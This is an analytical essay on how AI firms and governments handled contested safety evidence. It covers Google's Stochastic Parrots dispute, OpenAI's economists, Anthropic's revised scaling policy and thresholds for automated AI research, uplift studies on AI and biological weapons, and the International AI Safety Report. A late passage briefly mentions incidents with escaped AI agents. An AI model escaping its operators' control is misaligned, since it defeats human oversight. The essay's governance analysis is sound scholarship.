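A language model is a computer system trained to predict text. In October 2020, four authors submitted a critique of research on such models to an academic conference, according to *Stochastic Parrots*, a magazine article by Sánchez García and Gasser. Two of them, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led Google's AI ethics team. The other two, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, worked at the University of Washington.

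Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether language models could be too big. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Little more than two years later, Google's Switch-C had about 1.6 trillion. The authors based their recommendations on a review of other people's research and ran no experiments of their own.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first discussed the energy used by large language models. It cited an earlier estimate that developing one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. It also argued that the people most exposed to climate change would gain least from these models, because most of the largest ones worked in English.

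"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that training models on huge quantities of internet text favours whoever writes most online. OpenAI had built the data for GPT-2 from pages linked on Reddit, where 67 per cent of American users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. Filtering could make the bias worse. One dataset left out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, which also removed pages that gay and transgender people had written about their own lives. The paper recommended that developers collect only as much text as they could document.

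A language model learns which words tend to follow which, and the best-known argument of Bender and colleagues is that it does so "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". In their view, readers supply the meaning themselves, because they are used to text that somebody meant. Their example of the danger was a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

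### Google's objections

Google required its researchers to get internal approval before publishing. In November 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had sent it for review a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also said it fell below Google's standard because it overlooked recent research on making models more efficient and less biased.

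Gebru complained that managers had reached their decision without discussing the objections with her. She asked who had raised them and said she would arrange to leave if Google did not tell her. In early December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but she said it had fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The paper came out in March and listed "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether", as its fourth author.

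Dean's point about energy had some merit. Later in 2021, he and other Google researchers calculated that the 284-tonne estimate was about 88 times too high for the search as Google actually ran it. The published paper repeats the estimate without any warning, although it does describe several ways of making models smaller. It also says much more about finding bias than about reducing it. But these are ordinary complaints about a review article, and the usual response is to ask for changes. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Gebru's colleagues said that many Google papers went through internal review with a day's notice or less, so Google seems to have applied its rule more strictly to a paper it disliked.

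In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review that year for "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before working on subjects such as face analysis. In at least three cases Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively, and one manager asked for a positive tone. Asking for a positive tone is hard to defend as quality control, though a company has good reasons to check papers for trade secrets and legal risks.

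### How the paper aged and the title became a slogan

Several of the paper's warnings have held up. It pointed out that running a popular model could use far more energy than training it, which matters more now that chatbots have hundreds of millions of users. It warned that larger models are more likely to reveal personal details from their training data. It also correctly observed that people readily treat fluent text as if someone meant it.

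"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" said that even large corporations probably could not afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changes in language, but developers now replace their leading models within months. The paper also suggested that work on ever larger models might be leading researchers "down the garden path", away from real progress. According to Anthropic (2026), models that had been little more than chat programs in 2023 could, by February 2026, write and run code, use computers and carry out tasks in many steps. Whether such a system understands anything is still disputed, but the paper's argument was about models that learned only from text, and developers have since added images, human ratings and tests of whether a program works to the training.

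The affair soon overshadowed the paper. Sam Charrington introduced his podcast interview with Bender and Mitchell, *Can Language Models Be Too Big?*, by saying that the main priority was to focus on the paper's message. People then began to use "stochastic parrot", a phrase from the paper's title, apart from that message. In December 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, joked online that he and everyone else were stochastic parrots. The American Dialect Society later chose the phrase as its AI-related word of the year for 2023.

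People now use the phrase "stochastic parrots" mostly as a verdict on what AI can do. Sceptics use it to dismiss reports of dangerous abilities, and enthusiasts treat each new ability as a refutation of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Both groups read the paper selectively, since most of it is about costs, data and accountability, and a model that writes excellent code can still have undocumented training data. One passage describes models "used as stochastic parrots" to distinguish generating text from a use the paper presents as valuable, recognising speech to make captions for deaf people.

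### OpenAI's economists

The disputed paper at Google is public, so anyone can compare it with the objections. The dispute at OpenAI is harder to judge because no blocked study is publicly known.

In December 2025 *WIRED* reported, citing four anonymous sources, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. The sources said this contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team, in an account quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, his farewell message to colleagues described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI.

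Shortly afterwards Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on "hard subjects", according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reports his reason, that people expect OpenAI "to take agency for the outcomes" because it puts AI into the world. In public, the company said that it had only widened the team's scope, and described the team's work as rigorous analysis of both the benefits of AI and the disruption.

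Kwon's argument justifies a company doing more than publishing, but not publishing less. His memo also does not prove the accusation. A company cannot study everything, and a manager may reject a weak paper about job losses for the same reason he would reject a weak paper about productivity. To judge the accusation, an outsider would need to see which studies OpenAI had stopped or never started and check whether they leaned one way.

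The research OpenAI did publish gives a partial answer. In 2023 its researchers helped write a paper estimating that about 80 per cent of American workers could see AI affect at least a tenth of their tasks. In September 2025, the month Cunningham left, the company published a test of AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, in which the best models came close to the quality of experts' work. So OpenAI was willing to publish findings that might frighten workers, but these findings also advertise its product. The complaint was about research that would not, such as a study of what happens to accountants who lose their jobs.

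The team had also moved within the company. Fortune (2024) reported in October that OpenAI was disbanding its AGI Readiness group, which advised on how well prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI. OpenAI was moving the group's staff to other teams and giving its economic researchers a new manager. Fortune also wrote that by August about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in a matter of months. Fast-growing companies reorganise often, and their staff have plenty of other offers, but a reorganisation can still change which questions staff ask, even if nobody forbids any.

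The accusation became stronger as it spread. Cunningham's reported words were "de facto advocacy arm". In one of the Briefly summaries, this became "propaganda arm", and the headline described him as accusing OpenAI of hiding the truth. People who already distrusted the company had little reason to restore the milder wording.

### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards once tests showed that a model had passed a stated level of dangerous ability, much like the if-then protocols that Bommasani and his co-authors later recommended to governments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risk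 acceptable. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which often criticises the industry, took this commitment to mean that Anthropic would stop building models it could not control.

Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement. Its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", unable to show either that a model was safe or that it was dangerous. It faced "an anti-regulatory political climate". Some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

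Measurement was difficult, as Anthropic had already admitted. On 10 February, in the update log for its policy, Anthropic (2026) judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Tests of biological knowledge had the same problem, because the models passed the quick tests and newer models appeared before the slow laboratory trials were finished.

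But uncertainty does not by itself justify dropping a promise to stop. Under the old policy, Anthropic responded to unclear results by adding the safeguards anyway. As the announcement acknowledges, unclear results make it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. The political climate mattered for a similar reason. Anthropic did not need a law to keep its own promise, but without one its rivals could carry on. As reasons for dropping the promise, uncertainty and the political climate therefore both depend on the argument about competition.

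Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument could well be right, but it would also be convenient for any company that wanted to keep selling, and each of Anthropic's competitors could use it too.

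The new policy still has conditions for delay, but they are harder to meet. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it both lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it can match them. A finding about Anthropic's own model used to be enough to trigger a delay, but the company now also needs a finding about its rivals, who keep their unreleased models secret. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack this information.

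In return, Anthropic promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. For highly capable models, it must give outside reviewers a nearly complete version of the report if it has removed important material from the public one. It must also disclose when it relies on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and an independent trust must approve the report.

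*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argued that it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that nobody would follow, but warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Events since then have partly supported Anthropic. In April it clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in November it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. However, a company can easily call off a voluntary delay. Also in November, Anthropic's chief executive still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), though he wanted to slow it down.

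### Moving the threshold

Anthropic has repeatedly and publicly revised its thresholds and safeguards. In October 2024 it admitted finishing one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that the short interval had led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first had to apply one of its security standards, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered theft of a model by certain employees. Its explanation, that theft by the few employees capable of it hardly affected the risks in question, is reasonable, but the timing invites suspicion.

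The hardest threshold to define has been the one for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set it at the point where a model could compress two years of earlier progress into one. In April 2026 Anthropic explained that this meant the overall progress of AI, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not count. The changelog in a later version, dated 8 July, adds that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, but other sources of progress dried up and the overall pace stayed the same. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should detect runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace might simply continue. The clarification is sensible, but it also makes the threshold harder to cross.

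METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, then examined the models Anthropic had on 15 July. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from these models were low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), reading METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic had already met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had just told investors, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

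### What outsiders can check

Anthropic also reviewed METR's work before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove confidential information, and METR could disclose the removals and whether the missing material mattered. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative.

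Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. His explanation is more convincing than Google's was in 2020, because METR could publish a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic, though readers still have to take much of it on trust.

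Changes to staff or topics leave far less for outsiders to examine. Researchers whose paper is blocked can protest, as Gebru did, and a departing economist can write a farewell message. But a study that nobody proposes, because the people who would have proposed it now work elsewhere, leaves no record. The innocent explanation is also most often true for decisions about staff and topics, since every research organisation has to make them.

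Revising a threshold is the easiest method to observe. Anthropic publishes each version of its policy with a list of changes, so critics can follow the revisions in detail. Revising a threshold may also be the most powerful method, because a company that changes what a finding would trigger does not need to dispute or suppress the finding.

Some critics think companies should not set these thresholds at all. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), written before version 3, Khlaaf and Myers West compared AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, believed that in a democracy technologists should only estimate a risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken over the decision about how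 much risk to accept, and use talk of a race with China to justify accepting more.

The comparison is a little unfair, because engineers can estimate deaths from a reactor much better than anyone can estimate the effects of an AI system that does research. But the objection about who decides is strong, and Anthropic partly concedes it. The company writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough.

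## Evidence that AI could help make biological weapons, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic first activated its stricter safeguards in May 2025 out of concern about biological weapons, though it had not shown that its model could help anyone make one. By then, researchers had spent two years testing whether AI could provide such help, and American politicians had been citing the possibility for almost as long.

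The argument is about uplift, meaning how much better a person can perform a harmful task with an AI system than with older tools such as search engines. As with marginal risk, this comparison means a chatbot can give alarming answers and still provide no uplift. Researchers cannot ethically measure uplift on the real task, so they use substitutes such as exam questions, written plans or laboratory work with harmless materials. Much of the dispute is about how well these substitutes represent the real task.

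### A classroom exercise and a Senate hearing

The first widely cited evidence came from a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). Students and instructors without scientific training worked in three groups of three or four, and each group had an hour to question chatbots about causing a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses and outlined how a person might obtain them. Soice and colleagues concluded that as soon as scientists credibly identified a virus as able to cause a pandemic, chatbots would make it widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

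The paper's methods section described the work as a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous experiment. No group worked without a chatbot, so the exercise cannot show how much the students would have found with a search engine. The paper also acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert to reliably cause a pandemic. Kevin Esvelt, who conceived the study, was affiliated with a foundation that screens orders for synthetic DNA, and universal screening was one of the paper's recommendations. He therefore had a prior stake in that recommendation, though screening would be useful whether or not chatbots add to the danger.

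In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee about whether AI could help make biological weapons. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) he said that Anthropic had spent six months studying the question with biosecurity experts. He said that some steps in making a weapon required knowledge that people could not find on Google or in textbooks, and that current models could fill in some of these steps "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of these steps if nobody added safeguards.

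Amodei described the findings only in broad terms and offered senators a private briefing. There were good reasons to withhold the details, but outsiders could not check how Anthropic had made the comparison with Google. He also asked for tighter control of the supply of AI chips, compulsory safety tests before release, and money for the federal standards agency to improve those tests. Compulsory tests would cost Anthropic less than rivals that did not already test, so critics suspected regulatory capture, in which a firm publicises a risk to burden its competitors. But Amodei told the senators that such tests might slow AI development substantially, which would have hurt Anthropic too.

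The Washington Times (2023) left the condition about safeguards out of its opening sentence and reported Anthropic as warning that new AI tools "will" fuel the spread of biological weapons. Fox News kept the more cautious "could". The senators at the hearing were receptive. *The Future is Here* (2023), a note on the hearing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, described "bipartisan unanimity" on regulating AI.

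### The executive order of October 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, including any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the threshold was a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The executive order also directed officials to write standards for screening DNA orders, and federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that followed them.

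Nobody had yet published a controlled study of uplift. The public evidence consisted of demonstrations like the one at MIT, Anthropic's summary of its private findings, and a preliminary paper from RAND, a research institute that advises the American government. RAND's paper gave examples of troubling answers from chatbots but did not yet compare them with what was available on the internet. This evidence was thin support for a claim that chatbots were dangerous but better support for the order, because a duty to report tests is the kind of process regulation that Casper and colleagues recommend when evidence is missing.

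### Two studies with a comparison group

RAND published its full results in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). RAND recruited 12 teams of three researchers to play attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two also had a chatbot. They had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan of attack. Experts then scored each plan's biology and practical arrangements separately, on a scale from 1 to 9.

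The main measure was the geometric mean of the two scores, which is the square root of their product. It penalises plans with uneven scores, since 9 and 1 give 3, while an ordinary average would give 5. The teams with only the internet averaged 3.52 and those with chatbots averaged 3.30. If chatbots made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 64 per cent of the time. Every plan in the main comparison had serious flaws.

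Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what existing chatbots could help with, but four control teams are too few to support that conclusion. They acknowledged that differences between the teams probably mattered far more than access to a chatbot. One of the two chatbots also refused many questions, so the exercise partly tested its safeguards. For perspective, they cited a terrorism database in which only 36 of about 210,000 attacks over fifty years had involved a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero.

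The same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a trial with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4, its leading model. The biologists' version did not refuse dangerous questions. Each participant answered five questions about different stages of making a biological threat, and specialists marked the answers out of ten without knowing who had used the model.

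GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI pointed out that the trial could detect only very large effects and that it tested access to information, not laboratory work. The company suggested that its larger sample, different scoring and unrestricted model might explain why it saw a small gain and RAND did not.

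People can use an inconclusive result like this to support almost any position. The Independent wrote in the headline of *ChatGPT creator building ‘early warning system’ for AI biological weapon* that OpenAI "says it probably won't happen", although OpenAI had called the finding inconclusive and said that future systems might help attackers considerably. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the industry, argued by contrast that the biologists' gain in accuracy would have been statistically significant if OpenAI had not applied a strict correction for making many comparisons at once. Such corrections are normal when researchers want to avoid false alarms, but missing a danger may be the worse mistake in a safety test.

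Specialists in biological weapons were often less alarmed than newspapers were. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) complained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that headlines made sophisticated weapons seem within anyone's reach. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the risk depends on whom the tools help most. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the American government, expected most would-be users to lack materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill usually learned by doing.

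### Open models, funders and the California bill

The evidence mattered most to developers of open-weight models, who publish a model's parameters so that anyone can run and change it. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If chatbots gave real help with biological weapons, the case for restricting open release would be strong. If they did not, restrictions would hurt researchers and small companies with no safety benefit, and protect the large firms that sell access to closed models.

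*Propaganda or Science*, an online essay of November 2023, checked the citations on biological weapons in a policy paper that favoured restrictions. Its pseudonymous author concluded that the best evidence was Anthropic's account of data that nobody outside the company could see, and that the rest depended on one experiment without a control group, which seems to be the MIT exercise. The criticism was fair, and much of it was correct. Researchers who had run a similar exercise with an open model later conceded that, without a comparison with Google, their results did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk, but they said their main concern was future models. That reply has some merit, because a developer who waits for proof about a future model may have released it already, but it means that the experiment only illustrates a forecast.

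Biden's own Commerce Department was also unconvinced. In a July 2024 review that the executive order had requested, it found too little evidence either to justify restricting open models or to rule out restrictions later, and it recommended monitoring. This looks like instrumental use of evidence, since officials in a government worried about AI risk declined to use weak evidence to justify a stricter rule.

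Other critics focused on funding. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), wrote to RAND about its role in drafting the executive order. He noted that Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder with a long-standing interest in AI risk, had given RAND $16 million the previous year. He also wrote that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic. According to Anthropic, Matheny had left the trust in December 2023. Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", but most of its money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

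Moskovitz did have a stake in Anthropic. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, he transferred it to his charity in 2025, when it was reportedly worth about $500 million, to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The newspaper also quotes Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser, who said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior staff. RAND's own study is a better defence of RAND, because it published reassuring results about biological weapons even if its funders wanted alarming ones. The funding could still have influenced which questions RAND asked and which policies its staff recommended.

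California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and its list of "critical harms" began with biological and other weapons that cause mass casualties. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, take reasonable care to prevent such harms, and be able to shut their models down. Supporters of open models feared a developer would be liable for what other people did with altered copies of its model, although amendments had narrowed this risk. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill. After winning changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

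The two controlled studies on biology then available supported opponents of the bill who called the evidence thin. When Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, he demanded evidence, but he also objected that it ignored smaller models, which might turn out to be just as dangerous. He could consistently call the evidence of danger weak and say the bill would miss some of the danger if he wanted better research on which models to regulate. He also had an industry to protect, and he boasted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

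### Safeguards before proof

In April 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 difficult questions, many with images, about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists got about 22 per cent of the questions in their own specialities right. OpenAI's o3 model got about 44 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the experts. These figures were much more striking than the results of the 2024 uplift trials, but the test did not involve a novice asking for help.

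Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 the next month. In the company's own small trial, participants who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for those who had only the internet. Anthropic said it had not determined that the model had crossed its danger threshold but could no longer rule this out, so it applied the safeguards it had designed for models above the threshold. These included classifiers, programs that scan conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous requests, and stronger protection against theft of the model.

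OpenAI made a similar choice. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected some successors of o3 to reach the "high" biological risk level in its safety policy. In a post that month, OpenAI said it was not acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. In July, it treated its new ChatGPT agent as high-risk while saying it lacked definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

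Both companies had reversed the burden of proof by treating doubt about whether a model was dangerous as a reason to add safeguards, whereas in the debate over SB 1047 doubt had been a reason not to legislate. This was sensible, because laboratory trials lag behind the models and a single successful attack could kill a great many people. The companies could also afford it, because the classifiers let them keep selling to nearly everyone except some legitimate biologists, who were annoyed by the restrictions. Anthropic's later change to its policy suggests that precaution is harder to maintain when it requires a company to stop.

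Outside researchers disagreed about whether existing AI models made biological weapons a greater danger. Brent and McKelvey argued in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (June 2025) that they did, and that safety assessments relied too much on the idea that making a weapon requires tacit knowledge. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025), judged the existing studies immature and often speculative, and saw no immediate risk from the models available. Their co-authors included Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, who had taken opposite sides over "evidence-based" policy. The agreement between those two is mild evidence that the paper is fair, though some of the other authors worked for Cohere, which develops language models.

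### The laboratory trial

Public evidence about hands-on laboratory work was scarce, and most published studies were tiny or short. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) mentions tests at Los Alamos of how OpenAI's GPT-4o could help with standard laboratory tasks. The first large published study was *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Researchers randomly gave 77 of them AI models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers.

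Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Using harmless materials, they attempted five tasks that together represented the skills needed to produce a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the number of people who completed the three central tasks.

Four people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and about 19 per cent without it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

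Other results suggested a small benefit. In growing cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the tasks at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After seeing the low success rates, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could plausibly have reduced the likelihood of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

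The participants' habits help explain the modest effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Heavy AI users did no better at growing cells than light users. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, a task that experts had expected to depend on tacit knowledge. This partly supports Brent and McKelvey, because the barrier was lower than many specialists assumed, but the novices overcame it with ordinary websites and videos.

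The trial began almost exactly two years after Amodei's testimony, at the early end of his forecast, and the models were still some way from supplying all the missing pieces to novices. This counts against the faster version of his forecast but hardly refutes it, because he spoke of a risk, gave a range up to 2026, and did not limit his concern to novices. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case, since newer models and more practised users might do better.

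The funders of this trial also had an interest in its result. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, helped pay for it, as did Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological risks. Each had a representative on the board that authorised publication, though the researchers said the funders had no authority over the trial's design. A finding of large uplift would have helped Sentinel Bio's cause, while developers might have been spared some regulation if the trial had found none. The published result is awkward for both funders because it doesn't justify either alarm about the risk or dismissing it.

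### Why the tests disagree

A model that can answer an expert's question may still be little help to a novice. Experts wrote the questions in the virology test in technical language. A beginner has to know what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong, and carry out the work by hand. In the laboratory trial, the models often gave wrong answers on a task that involved analysing genetic sequences, and novices were poorly equipped to catch the errors.

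A planning exercise comes between the two. It reflects how hard people find the model to use but omits the practical work, and its result depends heavily on what participants can find elsewhere. In OpenAI's trial, people without GPT-4 found published instructions more easily than the company had expected, which left less room for the model to help.

Some of the apparent disagreement is statistical noise. RAND's small loss, OpenAI's small gain and the laboratory estimate of 1.4 are all consistent with a modest benefit that none of the studies could measure well. The larger gain in Anthropic's planning trial may reflect a better model, a different task or a small sample.

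None of these figures is an estimate of how many people AI might kill. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by Righetti (2025), a senior author of the laboratory trial, is about how to get from such figures to that estimate. The estimate also depends on how many people would try, what skills they already have and how much damage a successful attempt would do. Experts who agree about the trials can disagree about all of these factors.

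### What survived the change of president

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. He gave no reason that concerned biology, although RAND's result would have been a respectable argument for dropping the order's reporting requirement.

In July 2025 the administration nevertheless included a section on biosecurity in its AI Action Plan, accepting that AI could help malicious people make dangerous pathogens. Under the plan, institutions with federal research money would have to use DNA suppliers that screened orders and checked customers, and suppliers would share information about suspicious buyers. The government's AI testing centre would evaluate leading models for biological and other security risks. The plan also encouraged open-weight models and told the standards agency to remove references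 to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

One explanation is that hardly anyone in either party disputes the goal of keeping dangerous viruses from terrorists, whereas Republicans and Democrats disagree about what counts as misinformation or unfair bias. When Cruz attacked the section of Biden's order that contained its biological provisions, he argued about censorship, "woke" standards and favours for large companies, and did not discuss biological weapons.

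Covid had also given many Republicans their own reasons to worry about virus research. In May 2025 Trump signed an order restricting experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, a popular cause among people who believe the pandemic began with a laboratory leak. The order also gave officials 90 days to replace Biden's rules on DNA screening, but they missed the deadline.

The burden on AI companies is probably a bigger part of the explanation. DNA screening mostly burdens DNA suppliers and their customers, and it is worthwhile even if chatbots give would-be attackers no extra help. Compulsory reports from AI developers ended with Biden's order, while screening and government testing survived in the new plan. Biosecurity kept its support mainly in forms that required little of AI companies. Biosecurity can also help these companies sell their models. OpenAI's biodefence plan lists "trusted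 access" to its models for qualified defenders first among five priorities, ahead of faster vaccines and treatments, early warning and better diagnosis.

Politics cannot fully explain the government's response, because the evidence was also changing. Between Trump's revocation of Biden's AI executive order in January 2025 and his AI Action Plan that July, AI models outscored expert virologists on a difficult test and Anthropic activated stricter safeguards against biological weapons misuse. But the proposal to screen orders for synthetic DNA is older than these events, and both presidents adopted it.

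By September 2026 some Republicans seemed willing to go further. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* reported that John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, was working with Democrats on a bill about catastrophic risks, including biological weapons. On the day of the report, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". The laboratory trial had evidently not ended interest in the subject, but incidents with escaped AI agents that summer had done far more to revive it.

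That month Anthropic also said it had stopped several scientists from using Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If the company judged these cases correctly, they involve trained people, whom the laboratory trial deliberately excluded. CBS News also reported that the administration was keeping its voluntary framework for testing new models secret, so outsiders could not tell what it asked developers to do about biological risks. A bill requiring developers to test for these risks would show whether Republican support for biosecurity extends to rules that burden AI companies.

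## The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations panel

Ministers are more likely to read a summary of the research than a laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices. Since 2024 the most prominent summary has probably been the International AI Safety Report. Governments agreed to support it at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead the work. In July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel, which Bengio co-chaired, published a report on much the same subject.

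### Who controls the text

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of rules, lets Bengio pick the writers and decide the report's scope and final wording. Each country that attended the Bletchley summit can nominate an expert to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts but does not approve them. If the panel members cannot agree, Bengio decides, and those who still object can add their views in a footnote or an appendix.

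The writers may cite research that has not been peer-reviewed, because the field moves quickly. They must stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations. Britain provides the staff through its government institute for testing AI models (the AI Safety Institute until 2025, now the AI Security Institute). The UK government (2025) said it would continue until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international host for the report.

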